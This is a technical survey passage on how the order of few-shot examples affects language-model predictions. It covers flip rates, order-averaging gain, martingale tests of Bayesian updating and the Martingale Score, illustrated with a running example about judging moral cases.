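The flip rate is the share of cases in which reordering reverses the verdict. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends heavily on how many orders one tries. Paruchuri and colleagues count a question as flipped if any of six orders gives a different answer, so adding orders can only raise the rate. Suppose the forgetting learner gives whichever verdict has a probability above one half. In the borrowed calculator case, its verdict is "wrong" after 12 of the 24 orders. Two orders drawn at random give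 different verdicts 52% of the time, while six do so 99% of the time. Because the same learner can produce such different rates, flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number of orders.

Flips are also a poor measure of how far the model moved. Raising the probability of "wrong" from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the verdict, while raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. The standard deviation of this probability across orders reflects the size of the change in both cases. So does the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With only two verdicts, this distance is the absolute difference in the probability of "wrong". It is 0.26 between the forgetting learner's two extreme orders.

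None of these measures shows the direction of an order effect, and a model's preference for certain positions can change while its flip rate barely moves. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports such a case on multiple-choice questions with shuffled options. A Llama model had a flip rate of about 55% when it answered directly and 53% when it reasoned first, a difference within the margin of error. But with reasoning, the spread of its success rate across the positions of the right answer fell from 5.56 to 0.81, so it had almost stopped favoring particular positions. For labeled cases, a simple measure of direction is the average probability of "wrong" when a "wrong" case comes last, minus the average when an "acceptable" case comes last. The forgetting learner's averages are 0.57 and 0.43, and the difference before rounding is about 0.15. A learner with a primacy effect would have a negative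 score.

A model's stated confidence is an unreliable substitute for running many orders, though asking for it takes less computation. Paruchuri and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions and found that the flip rate was 9 to 62 percentage points higher than the models' stated confidence implied.

### The cost of using one order

Another way to measure an order effect is to calculate how much using one arbitrary order in the prompt worsens the predictions. If a model gives probability $q$ to the correct answer, its log loss is $-\ln q$ nats. An even guess between two verdicts has a log loss of 0.693 nats, and a confident mistake has a much higher loss.

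Suppose some reference learner ignores order and gives each answer $y$ the probability $b(y)$. Let $q_g(y)$ be the model's probability after order $g$, and let $\bar q(y)$ be the average of these probabilities over the orders, which makes $\bar q$ the order-averaged predictor. Chlon and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint, revised in 2026, show that the expected loss of a single order splits into two parts:

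$$\mathbb{E}_g\Big[-\sum_y b(y)\ln q_g(y)\Big] = -\sum_y b(y)\ln \bar q(y) + J$$

The first part is the loss of the order-averaged predictor. The second is the order-averaging gain,

$$J = \sum_y b(y)\Big[\ln \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \ln q_g(y)\Big]$$

The gain is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero if the model gives the same probabilities in every order. (Chlon and colleagues subtract the reference learner's own loss from both sides, which leaves the gain unchanged.)

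Take the forgetting learner with the two orders 1,1,0,0 and 0,0,1,1, and let the Beta learner be the reference, with a probability of 0.5 for each verdict. After either order the forgetting learner gives one verdict 0.37 and the other 0.63, so its expected loss is

$$-0.5\ln 0.37 - 0.5\ln 0.63 \approx 0.728$$

The average of its two predictions is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. The gain is the difference, about 0.035 nats. Over all 24 orders, the gain is only about 0.015 nats, because most orders mix the labels and leave the learner closer to 0.5. The gain therefore depends on the choice of orders, as the flip rate does.

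In this example, the order-averaged predictor matches the Beta learner exactly, so order accounts for all of the forgetting learner's excess loss. Other learners can gain nothing from order-averaging and still predict badly. A learner that always assigns probability 0.9 to "wrong" is insensitive to order, but its loss here is about 0.51 nats higher than the Beta learner's.

Chlon and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reordering the cases can change the predictions of a model close to the reference. If we pick two orders at random, the average squared distance between the resulting predictions is at most twice the model's average excess loss. The limit is fairly loose, because an excess of 0.035 nats still permits a typical distance of 0.26. Whether losses this small are enough to defend the claim that language models are Bayesian learners is a separate dispute, which depends on the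 martingale tests.

Another difficulty is that moral probes may have no agreed reference. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't need one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each order's prediction with the model's own average prediction, $\bar q$. This divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. The average distance from $\bar q$ is at most the square root of half the average divergence. For the forgetting learner's two orders, the bound is 0.131 and the actual distance is 0.130. A study of moral cases could report both figures without deciding whether borrowing the calculator was wrong.

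### Reordering experiments with exam questions and evidence

Chlon and colleagues measured the gain on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 questions, each with eight solved examples in 16 random orders. The probability of the right answer had a standard deviation of 0.016 across orders, less than a fifth of the forgetting learner's. Averaging the predictions reduced the loss by 0.0023 nats, from 0.7235 to 0.7212, which is tiny but clearly distinguishable from zero. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. The averaged predictions were wrong on 359 questions, and the model had got 319 of those wrong in every order.

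The reduction in loss was about 20 times larger on multiple-choice questions derived from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss fell from 1.542 nats with one order to 1.495 with eight. Adding the second order produced just over half of this reduction, about what one would expect, since averaging two independent orders halves the variance. Accuracy stayed near 43%. In both experiments, averaging improved the probabilities without making many more answers correct.

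The largest gain came from a task with documents instead of solved examples. The models answered binary questions using 3 to 60 short passages of evidence, and the experiment covered 3,059 questions with 16 orders each. Averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word) for a Qwen model and by 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B. A typical single order gave the scored answer about 10% less probability than the average did for Qwen, and about 1% less for Llama. Because the gain differed tenfold between two models of similar size, neither result is a good basis for generalizing.

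*Predictable Compression Failures*, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes this experiment in more detail. The scored answer was the one the model itself preferred in the original order, whether or not it was correct. The saving of 0.104 nats therefore measures how unstable the model's probabilities were, and it doesn't show that averaging made the answers more accurate by that amount. The shuffling was also limited: the passages moved only within six bands, so a passage at the start never reached the end. (The conference paper calls the first model Qwen2-7B and the preprint calls it Qwen2.5-7B, but the figures are the same.)

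These models date from 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the MMLU and GSM8K results come from a preprint. Larger and newer models may well behave differently. Among the 18 models Paruchuri and colleagues tested, the more capable ones changed their answers less often. Even the most consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4% of items (including the noise floor) when options, passages, documents or images were reordered.

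Paruchuri and colleagues also ran a smaller test that reordered solved examples, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, at most 0.5% of the answers flipped. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, between 32% and 54% did. They suggest this is because a mathematics problem has one correct answer, while many programs can solve the same task, and the examples may influence which one a model writes. Their noise-floor control didn't cover these runs, so some of the programming flips may have nothing to do with order. A moral probe has features of both tasks. It allows only two verdicts, but when the labeled cases support rules A and B equally, nothing in the prompt determines which verdict is right, so order could have more influence on the answer.

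## Martingale tests of Bayesian updating

A reordering experiment compares a model's answers after the same cases in different orders. We can also test exchangeability without comparing orders, because a learner who regards the cases as exchangeable must give the next label and every later label the same probability. If a model's forecasts change on average for labels further ahead, it isn't treating the labels as exchangeable, even if shuffling the prompt doesn't change its verdicts.

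### The martingale property

Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. With $z_i$ for a case together with its verdict, it requires that for every number of observations $n$, every distance $k$ and every possible value $z$,

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Exchangeability implies this because swapping positions $n+1$ and $n+k$ turns the sequences that begin with $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and have $z$ in position $n+1$ into the sequences with the same beginning and $z$ in position $n+k$. An exchangeable learner gives a sequence the same probability before and after the swap, so both collections have the same total probability. Dividing each total by the probability of the shared beginning gives the equation.

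After the cases of Ana, Ben and Carla, the learner with rules A and B assigns probability 0.82 to the label "wrong" for the next harmless case. If that label is "wrong", its forecast for the case after rises to 0.89, and if it is "acceptable", the forecast falls to 0.5. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of the labels, is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82. The next label will change the forecast, but the expected change is zero. A gambler's fortune in a fair game has the same property, and mathematicians call any such sequence a martingale.

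The martingale property also applies to cases the model generates itself. Suppose a model makes up five more labeled cases in the style of the prompt before judging the borrowed calculator case. Over many repetitions, its average probability for "wrong" should equal the probability it gives without the made-up cases, because they contain no information the model didn't already have. Falck and colleagues call a systematic change an "introspective hallucination", since the model's own output has changed its judgment.

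The model has to generate the extra cases. If an experimenter always added "acceptable" cases, even a perfect Bayesian's forecast would fall every time, and the drop would show only that the experimenter had picked the labels.

A failure doesn't prove that a learner is incoherent, either. One example is the learner who thinks the community may reconsider its standard between cases. If Carla's case came first, this learner gives "wrong" a probability of 0.78 for the next label and 0.72 for the one after, because the standard is more likely to have changed by then. Both numbers are correct given its beliefs. The martingale test, like the shuffle test, is only fair if the model has reason to think the observations are exchangeable. Falck and colleagues did tell their models that they were, in the wording quoted earlier.

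### Three statistics

The test gives a model $n$ observations and has it repeatedly generate $m$ more from the same starting list. In the coin-tossing experiments, the prompt held a list such as "1,0,0,1,0" and the model wrote further tosses. Falck and colleagues collected 200 continuations in each of these settings and analyzed them in three ways.

The drift statistic compares the first half of each continuation with the second half. If $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the $i$th value the model generates in continuation $j$, and $J$ is the number of continuations,

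$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left( z^{(j)}_{n+i} - z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2} \right)$$

If 62% of the tosses in the first halves are 1s and 55% in the second halves, $T_1$ is 0.07. For a martingale, $T_1$ is zero apart from sampling noise. With measurements instead of coin tosses, one can also compare the squares of the values to detect a change in their spread.

A model could pass this check and still be streaky, tending to repeat whatever it has just written while its overall share of 1s stays put. The correlation statistic is meant to catch such behavior. For a chosen distance $k$ greater than 1, it is in essence the average of the following product over every position $t$ in every continuation:

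$$z_t \, (z_{t+1} - z_{t+k})$$

When a Bayesian learner generates a 1, that 1 becomes evidence about the coin and raises the probability of a 1 at every later position by the same amount. The average should therefore also be zero, apart from noise, whereas for a streaky model it is positive.

The spread statistic reflects how much the model has learned. It is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of estimates of the coin's bias, each made from the generated tosses of one continuation alone. The range is wide when the model is unsure of the bias, because it then generates tosses as if the coin were heavy on 1s in some continuations and light in others. The range should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of observed tosses grows, so four times as many tosses halve it. A model can satisfy the martingale property and still fail this test of its learning rate.

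To allow for noise, Falck and colleagues simulated the same procedure 300 times with a reference Bayesian learner, which for coins was the Beta(1,1) learner. They counted a drift or correlation statistic as a violation if it fell outside the range of the simulated values.

One detail of the design matters a great deal here. For the drift and correlation checks, they reshuffled the observed data before every continuation, so each result is an average over many orders. A model could respond strongly to order and still pass, provided its responses canceled out. (For the spread statistic they kept one order within each run.)

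### What Falck and colleagues found

The coins came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones ($m = n/2$), most models stayed within the Bayesian range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated tosses ($m = 2n$). The larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, so the more capable models in this comparison were less Bayesian. Falck and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

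In the Gaussian task, the models saw 100 draws from a bell-shaped distribution with an unknown mean and generated 50 more. Every model tested on this task except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings.

The remaining task most resembles a list of labeled cases. Each record listed whether a patient had a fever and whether they had a made-up disease. Half of the patients had a fever, and the disease was present in 70% of them and 30% of the rest. The models saw 80 patients and generated 40 more. (The paper's appendix gives 100 and 50.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated the martingale property.

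Measured by the spread statistic on the fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as tosses accumulated. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about the strict hypothesis, since one real violation is enough to falsify it. Some of their results are better evidence than others against the looser hypothesis that models are approximately Bayesian. The long coin runs are the weakest evidence because, as they note, small errors accumulate. A model that errs at 1% of steps will err at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses, but in 63% of runs of 100. The Gaussian failures occurred in short runs, but the model had to write each number in several pieces,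 which is harder than writing a 0 or a 1. The diagnosis task is the best evidence against approximate Bayesian learning because it had short runs and one-word answers, but it covers only two models.

### A follow-up on newer models

These results are from 2024, and the newest models tested date from 2023. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property on two later models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used a different task from the coin tests, in which each model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, with all its earlier answers in view. They read the probability of each option directly at every step.

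On a commonsense question given to Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that a settled average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They shortened the drift by asking the model the plain question separately and putting a few of its answers into the prompt as "seeds". Fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones reduced the drift further.

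A forecast can be steady but inaccurate. When Llama-3.1-8B answered repeatedly without seed answers, its average answer was right on 50% of the commonsense questions, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. With five seed answers, its average answer was also right on 78%.

This differs from the coin results, where short runs mostly passed and long ones failed, possibly because the coin runs started after 50 observations and these started with none. Forecasts may drift most when the prompt contains little data to constrain them, which would also explain why seeds help. If so, we should expect drift in a prompt with three or four labeled cases. This is a guess from two quite different experiments, neither of which used moral cases.

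### What each test misses

The forgetting learner from the reordering experiments, which moves its forecast 30% of the way toward each new label, passes the martingale test exactly. If its present forecast is $p$, its next forecast will be $0.7p + 0.3$ with probability $p$ and $0.7p$ otherwise, and these average

$$p(0.7p + 0.3) + (1-p)(0.7p) = p$$

So after the labels 1,1,0,0, the learner gives the next label, and every later one, a probability of 0.37 of being "wrong". After 0,0,1,1, it gives them all 0.63. Each forecast is the same for every future label, but its value depends on the order of the four cases.

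The drift and correlation statistics can't detect this, but the spread statistic would, because the forgetting learner never becomes more certain with more observations. If it continues the list with its own labels, it eventually repeats one label forever, so its long-run share of "wrong" is 0 or 1 no matter how many observations it started from.

Now consider a majority learner. It gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever label is ahead so far and 0.5 to each when they are tied. It looks only at the counts, so reordering the cases in its prompt never changes its answer. But after a single "wrong" it forecasts "wrong" for the next label with probability 0.9, and for the label after that with

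$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

It has changed its forecast without hearing anything new, so it fails.

| Learner | Same forecast in every order of the cases | Same forecast for the next label and later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | yes | yes |
| Forgetting | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no |

Establishing exchangeability requires both tests. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), which draws on Falck and colleagues to caution social scientists, conflates the two conditions, and the forgetting learner shows why that is a mistake. For bare labels with two values, passing both tests at every sequence length is also sufficient. If the next label and the one after it have the same probability of being "wrong", then "wrong, acceptable" must be exactly as probable as "acceptable, wrong". If their order also doesn't affect the learner's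 later forecasts, swapping any two neighboring labels leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged. Any reordering can be made through a series of such swaps, so all orderings of the same labels are equally probable.

The majority learner's test results also depend heavily on where the test starts. After 35 "wrong" labels and 15 "acceptable" ones, it will continue the list with about 90% "wrong" labels, and it has practically no chance of returning to a tie. Its forecast doesn't drift and its labels aren't streaky, so it would pass the checks that it fails after one label. A good result at $n = 50$ is therefore weak evidence about how a learner updates after only a handful of cases. It also doesn't show that the forecast is right, since a learner that used the proportion of each label would predict about 70% "wrong".

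### Chlon and colleagues' reply

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail these tests but dispute how much that matters. A predictor gets its score from the labels that actually arrive, in the order in which they arrive. Nobody charges it for what it would have predicted after some other arrangement. Let $L_n(Q)$ be the model's total log loss over $n$ labels and $L_n(B)$ that of a Bayesian reference, with $q_t$ and $b_t$ for their predictions at step $t$. If the labels come from the process the reference assumes, then

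$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[L_n(Q) - L_n(B)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_B\,\mathrm{KL}(b_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Here KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model whose predictions stay close to the reference at each step will do almost as well as the reference in total, whether or not its probabilities satisfy exchangeability. On this view, it makes sense to measure how much a violation worsens the model's predictions.

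They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on random strings of two symbols. After 256 observations, the loss on the next symbol exceeded the Bayesian prediction's by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. A bit is the loss from an even guess between two symbols. With four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, they mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into each model's probabilities, which limits the loss from a confident mistake.

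A model would incur a loss of 0.020 bits by forecasting about 0.58 when the Bayesian forecast is 0.5. The smaller model's probabilities were off by about 0.04 on average and by 0.24 in the worst case. Its average error is respectable, but 256 observations are enough to estimate the share of 1s to within about 0.03, so an error of 0.08 would be serious for a Bayesian learner.

Chlon and colleagues also checked whether a cruder learner, which uses each symbol's share of the observations so far as its probability, would explain Qwen's predictions equally well. This learner gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen, which happened in 52% of contexts after four observations of the two-symbol strings. Qwen's predictions, averaged over orders, were clearly closer to the Bayesian reference than to this learner, especially when there were few observations. This is evidence for something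 like Bayesian caution in small samples.

In the same paper, Chlon and colleagues trained five small networks from scratch on coin tosses. One, which resembles the majority learner, received no information about position, so its predictions ignored the order of earlier tosses to within rounding error. Over 200 tosses, the networks' loss exceeded the Bayesian reference's by about 0.002 bits per toss on an average order and by 0.005 to 0.010 on the worst order sampled. If those ranges cover all five networks, as they appear to, then even the network that ignored order did worse on some orders of the same tosses than on others. The paper attributes the gap between the worst and average orders to the order-averaging gain, but that gain is zero for a network that ignores order. The gap more likely arises because, as with the majority learner, different orders take the network through different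 partial lists, and its forecasts for those lists are inconsistent with one another.

### A handful of moral cases

The reply is a good answer to the claim that failing a martingale test makes a model useless as a predictor, but it doesn't easily apply to a moral rule learned from three or four cases.

The most obvious difficulty is that the small losses come from long lists. For the two-symbol strings, the paper's tables don't give the loss for a single order after only a few observations. They give losses for predictions averaged over orders, which for the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.011 bits after four observations and 0.002 after 256. But these figures aren't comparable with the 0.020, because averaging removes the order effect and because they use the divergence in the opposite direction.

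Another of their tasks is closer to labeled cases because each example pairs an input with an answer. The prompt listed pairs of digits related by a noisy straight-line rule, and the model had to complete a new pair. The smaller model lost 0.77 bits relative to the Bayesian prediction after four pairs, 0.59 after eight and 0.13 after 100. The gap shrank as the number of examples grew, though the losses would be smaller for verdicts, which have two possible answers instead of ten.

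It is also unclear which Bayesian learner should be the standard. After Ana, Ben and Carla, the learner with rules A and B assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.82, while the Beta(1,1) learner, which doesn't use rules, assigns it 0.6. Both treat the cases as exchangeable, and neither has made an error. But if the first forecast is the standard, the second has a loss of 0.16 bits, eight times what Chlon and colleagues report for Qwen at 256 observations. With so few cases, a loss measured against one particular prior may mostly reflect the choice of prior. The shuffle and martingale tests avoid this problem because every exchangeable learner must pass them, whatever its prior.

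Finally, accumulated loss is the wrong measure for someone who wants one verdict. A shift from 0.46 to 0.54 adds very little to the total loss over hundreds of predictions, but it determines whether borrowing the calculator is judged "acceptable" or "wrong". A model can predict labels nearly as well as a Bayesian and still reach a moral verdict that depends on whether Carla's case came first.

### Taking the Bayesian picture as an assumption

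Some researchers keep the Bayesian account as a working assumption and check whether a model suits a given task. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) assume that a model's predictions are exchangeable, or close to it.

1. Give the model some examples and let it generate more. The enlarged list stands in for one hypothesis about the task.
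2. With that list in the prompt, have the model generate a fresh set of examples.
3. Calculate how surprising the model finds the fresh set and how surprising it finds real examples held back from the prompt.
4. Repeat, and record how often the generated set is at least as surprising as the real one.

If this share is very low, the real examples look unusual even under the model's own hypotheses, and one shouldn't trust the model with the task. Jesson and colleagues prove that the share equals the posterior predictive p-value, a standard statistical measure of fit, under the Bayesian assumption and with infinitely long generated lists.

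The experiments used Llama-2-7B with 4 to 64 examples and 10 generated ones. The model classified film reviews and news topics well, but was close to chance at judging whether medical questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. The version of the method described here distinguished the two kinds of task better than chance at every threshold tested.

For moral cases, the method could show that a set of verdicts is unfamiliar to a model, perhaps because the model can't represent the rule behind them. It can't show whether the model would have learned the same rule from another order, because it assumes that order makes no difference. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an approach that relies less on this assumption. It shuffles the examples at prediction time and filters out generated data that doesn't fit Bayesian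 behavior. This may well improve the predictions, but it imposes exchangeability on the model from outside.

### The Martingale Score

A related test measures how a model's opinion changes while it reasons. It relies on the fact that a coherent learner's probability for a fixed claim, such as "this act was wrong", must equal the probability it expects, on average, to hold later. This fact is more general than the one behind the coin tests because it doesn't require exchangeability. Even the learner who expects the community's standard to change can't expect to become more confident that Ana's act was wrong under today's standard, because if it did, it should be more confident already.

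He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression. For each question they took the model's belief at an earlier point in its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and the change by a later point, $\Delta b$, and fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero if the earlier belief does not predict the direction of the change. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment.

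The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instructions, with advice to think critically, or with instructions to stick to their initial view. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

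With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum opinions, where all 18 scores were statistically significant. A score of 0.103 means that a belief starting at 0.9 moves upward by about 0.04 more per step than a belief starting at 0.5. Debate gave more mixed results, and for forecasts none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. Advice to think critically made little difference overall.

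The higher scores on forum opinions are interesting because those opinions are the closest to moral material in any of these tests. The paper's claim that these scores always exceed the forecasting scores for the same model and prompt is slightly too strong, since DeepSeek R1 scored higher on forecasting in debates under the critical-thinking prompt.

Random error in the ratings would lower the score. If the judge happens to rate an early belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a change of mind. This makes the positive scores more notable. However, a judge may also take a longer, more elaborate argument as a sign of greater confidence, which would raise the score. He and colleagues found that other models and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they all read the same increasingly elaborate text, so they could share this bias.

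Even a real positive slope can have more than one explanation. It may reflect entrenchment, but a model that starts too cautious and becomes properly confident as it works through a question will also score above zero. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the right answers. For forecasts, where the answers eventually became known, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which supports the entrenchment explanation. He et al. concede that they couldn't show this for paper reviews, and value questions have no answer key.

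None of the questions came with labeled cases, so the study doesn't show how models learn a rule from examples. One could adapt it by recording a model's belief in rule A after Ana's case, and again after adding a harmless case whose label is drawn at random using the model's own forecast probabilities. A positive slope over many such lists would suggest that the model favors its initial belief about the rule. A slope of zero would be harder to interpret. If we scored forecasts of the next label in the same way, the forgetting learner would get a zero even though its verdict on the calculator depends on which case came last.

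## The weight of first and last examples in few-shot prompts

The shuffle and martingale tests can show that order affects a model's answers, but not which positions in the prompt matter most. Researchers have studied that question since 2021 with tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, solving math problems and naming the capitals of countries. None of these tasks is moral, but the results give some idea of what to expect from a short list of labeled cases. They can be hard to interpret, because a model can favor the last label in a prompt without having learned a different rule from the examples.

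### The first studies

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that changing the order of a handful of examples could move a model's accuracy from near the best then known to the level of random guessing. This happened with models of all sizes, including the largest of the time, and did not depend on a particular set of examples. A good order for one model did not carry over to another, which counts against simple advice such as "put the clearest example last".

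*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes three tendencies that bias a model's answers. Models favor labels that appear often in the prompt (majority label bias), labels that appear near its end (recency bias) and words that were common in their training data (common token bias). Only the second is an order effect, since shuffling the examples changes neither the number of times each label appears nor the training data. (*Order Matters* credits this paper with blaming early examples, but the paper itself blames late ones.)

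In the running example, the majority bias pushes the model toward "wrong" whether Carla's "acceptable" comes first or last. The recency bias pushes it toward "acceptable" if hers comes last and toward "wrong" if it comes first.

Biases like these could explain how a bad order lowers a model's accuracy to chance. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that gives every question the same label is right half of the time. Lu and colleagues' method for finding good orders would detect this failure. They had the model write its own test questions, then compared the candidate orders by the entropy of the model's answers. If entropy is measured on the labels the model gives, it is zero when all the labels are the same.

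### Reordering compared with replacing

*Order Matters* compared the effects of reordering and replacing examples. For each task, it drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders and scored every combination on 500 test questions. The prompts held between 8 and 28 examples. Over 15 models, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.25 points across sets in the same order. At 1.97 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about 6 points, a moderate effect that is far smaller than the extremes reported in 2021.

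The comparison may slightly understate the effect of replacing examples relative to reordering them. The study sorted each set by label before applying a permutation. If every set had two examples of each label, as the prompt lengths suggest, replacing the set left the sequence of labels unchanged. Reordering changed that sequence, so some of the sensitivity to order could come from the labels alone.

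Larger models were often less sensitive to order. In the Qwen2.5 family, the spread across orders fell from 2.2 points with half a billion parameters to 1.2 points with 7 billion. But in the Llama 3 family, the largest model tested was the most sensitive, with a spread of 2.8 points. For GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model in the study, reordering the examples had a larger effect (2.3 points) than replacing them (2.0). The abstract calls this model "GPT-5", but the study did not test the full-size GPT-5.

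Accuracy can stay nearly constant across example orders even when individual answers change. Suppose the model is so evenly split between two plausible answers on 50 of the 500 questions that each new order effectively picks one at random. Its answers under any two orders would then differ on about 25 questions, yet accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) has a similar problem. It treats order effects as minor in its experiments on text classification and linear regression, where the standard deviation of the loss across orders was only about 11% of the mean loss. The forgetting learner, which moves 30% of the way toward each new label, would look even steadier by this measure. If "wrong" is the correct answer for half of the test cases, the standard deviation of its loss over the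 24 orders of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev is about 2% of the mean. The variation is small because a shift toward "wrong" improves its predictions for half of the test cases and worsens them for the other half. But its verdict on the borrowed calculator depends entirely on the order, so an average score over a balanced test is weak evidence that individual verdicts are stable.

### What happens with more examples

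Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples and measured accuracy with each set in five random orders. On classification tasks, such as assigning a customer's question to a category, accuracy continued to vary little across orders, in line with earlier findings that order matters less with more examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution, accuracy varied more across orders as the number of examples grew.

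In classification, a model whose sensitivity to order fades as the list of examples gets longer must weigh labels more like the Beta(1,1) learner, which gives each label less weight as the list grows. The forgetting learner would become more sensitive, because the last few labels always keep the same large share of the weight. The standard deviation of its forecast across orders would rise from 0.09 with four labels, half of them "wrong", to about 0.21 in a very long list. But a prompt with three or four moral cases is so short that this fading has hardly begun.

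The evidence that the spread grows with more examples is weaker for reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues repeated the test with a new set of examples and reported the spread at each length. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, it rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. For Llama-3.1-8B on geometry, it varied between 3.6 and 8.1 points with no steady trend. A standard deviation estimated from only five orders can easily be half or one and a half times the true value, so none of these changes is very convincing by itself.

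*Order Matters* found the opposite difference between the two kinds of task. With eight examples in each prompt, the spread across orders was 2.7 points for news topics and 1.4 for school mathematics. The two studies are compatible if order matters more for labels than for worked solutions in short prompts, and the reverse in long ones.

Accuracy can also depend on which examples are next to each other, even if the first and last places have no special role. Chung and colleagues represented each worked example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured how sharply the path through the examples turned. Across random orders of 128 examples, straighter paths tended to go with higher accuracy (the correlation between total turning and accuracy was −0.55). They then arranged the same examples in one order with gentle turns and one with sharp turns. On geometry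 with 16 examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the problems after the gentle order and 72.7% after the sharp one. With 128 examples, this gap shrank from 7.7 points to 0.6. On number theory, the gap was between 2 and 3 points at every length.

These figures come from only one order of each kind, so part of the gaps could be noise. Still, they suggest that a test with moral cases should vary which cases are next to each other. A list that alternates between borrowing and promise-breaking may have a different effect from one that covers each topic in turn, even if both end with the same case.

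### The strength of the prior

A model already favors some answers before it sees any examples, and this may limit how much the examples can change its output. In *Task Schema and Binding*, a single-author preprint, Kim (2025) studied small tasks for which a model has different amounts of prior knowledge, such as matching countries to capitals (a lot) and matching letters to arbitrary numbers (almost none). Kim measured this prior knowledge as the probability that the model gives to the right answer without any examples.

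Across eight kinds of task, each tested with 24 orders of examples, the recency effect was stronger when the model's prior was weaker (rank correlation −0.49). The effect was 43% stronger on tasks with a low prior. Kim suggests that a model relies more on recent examples when it lacks prior knowledge, and that strong prior knowledge gives it a stable baseline.

Kim gives a p-value of 0.033, but a correlation of −0.49 over eight tasks would have a p-value of about 0.21, which is almost no evidence of a relationship. A correlation of that size would need about 19 data points to reach 0.033. Perhaps the analysis counted several models per task, in which case the points are not independent.

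The pattern, if it is real, also has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose reordering the examples always changes the odds of an answer by a factor of 4. If the odds are otherwise even, they are 1:2 in one order and 2:1 in the other, so the probability goes from 0.33 to 0.67. If the model already favors the answer by 20:1, the odds go from 10:1 to 40:1, and the probability only goes from 0.91 to 0.98. The recent examples influence the odds equally in both cases, but the probability changes less when it is already close to 1. Kim doesn't say how recency was scored, so we can't tell whether this accounts for the result.

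Almost any model can tell without labeled cases that it's wrong to break a borrowed camera and hide it, so the order of those cases should make little difference to that verdict. Order should matter more when the answer is less certain, as with borrowing a calculator over lunch, and more still for an invented rule, such as one against lending anything blue. An experimenter can check this by asking the model about each test case without any labeled cases, then comparing the order effects on the ones it answers firmly and the ones it is unsure about.

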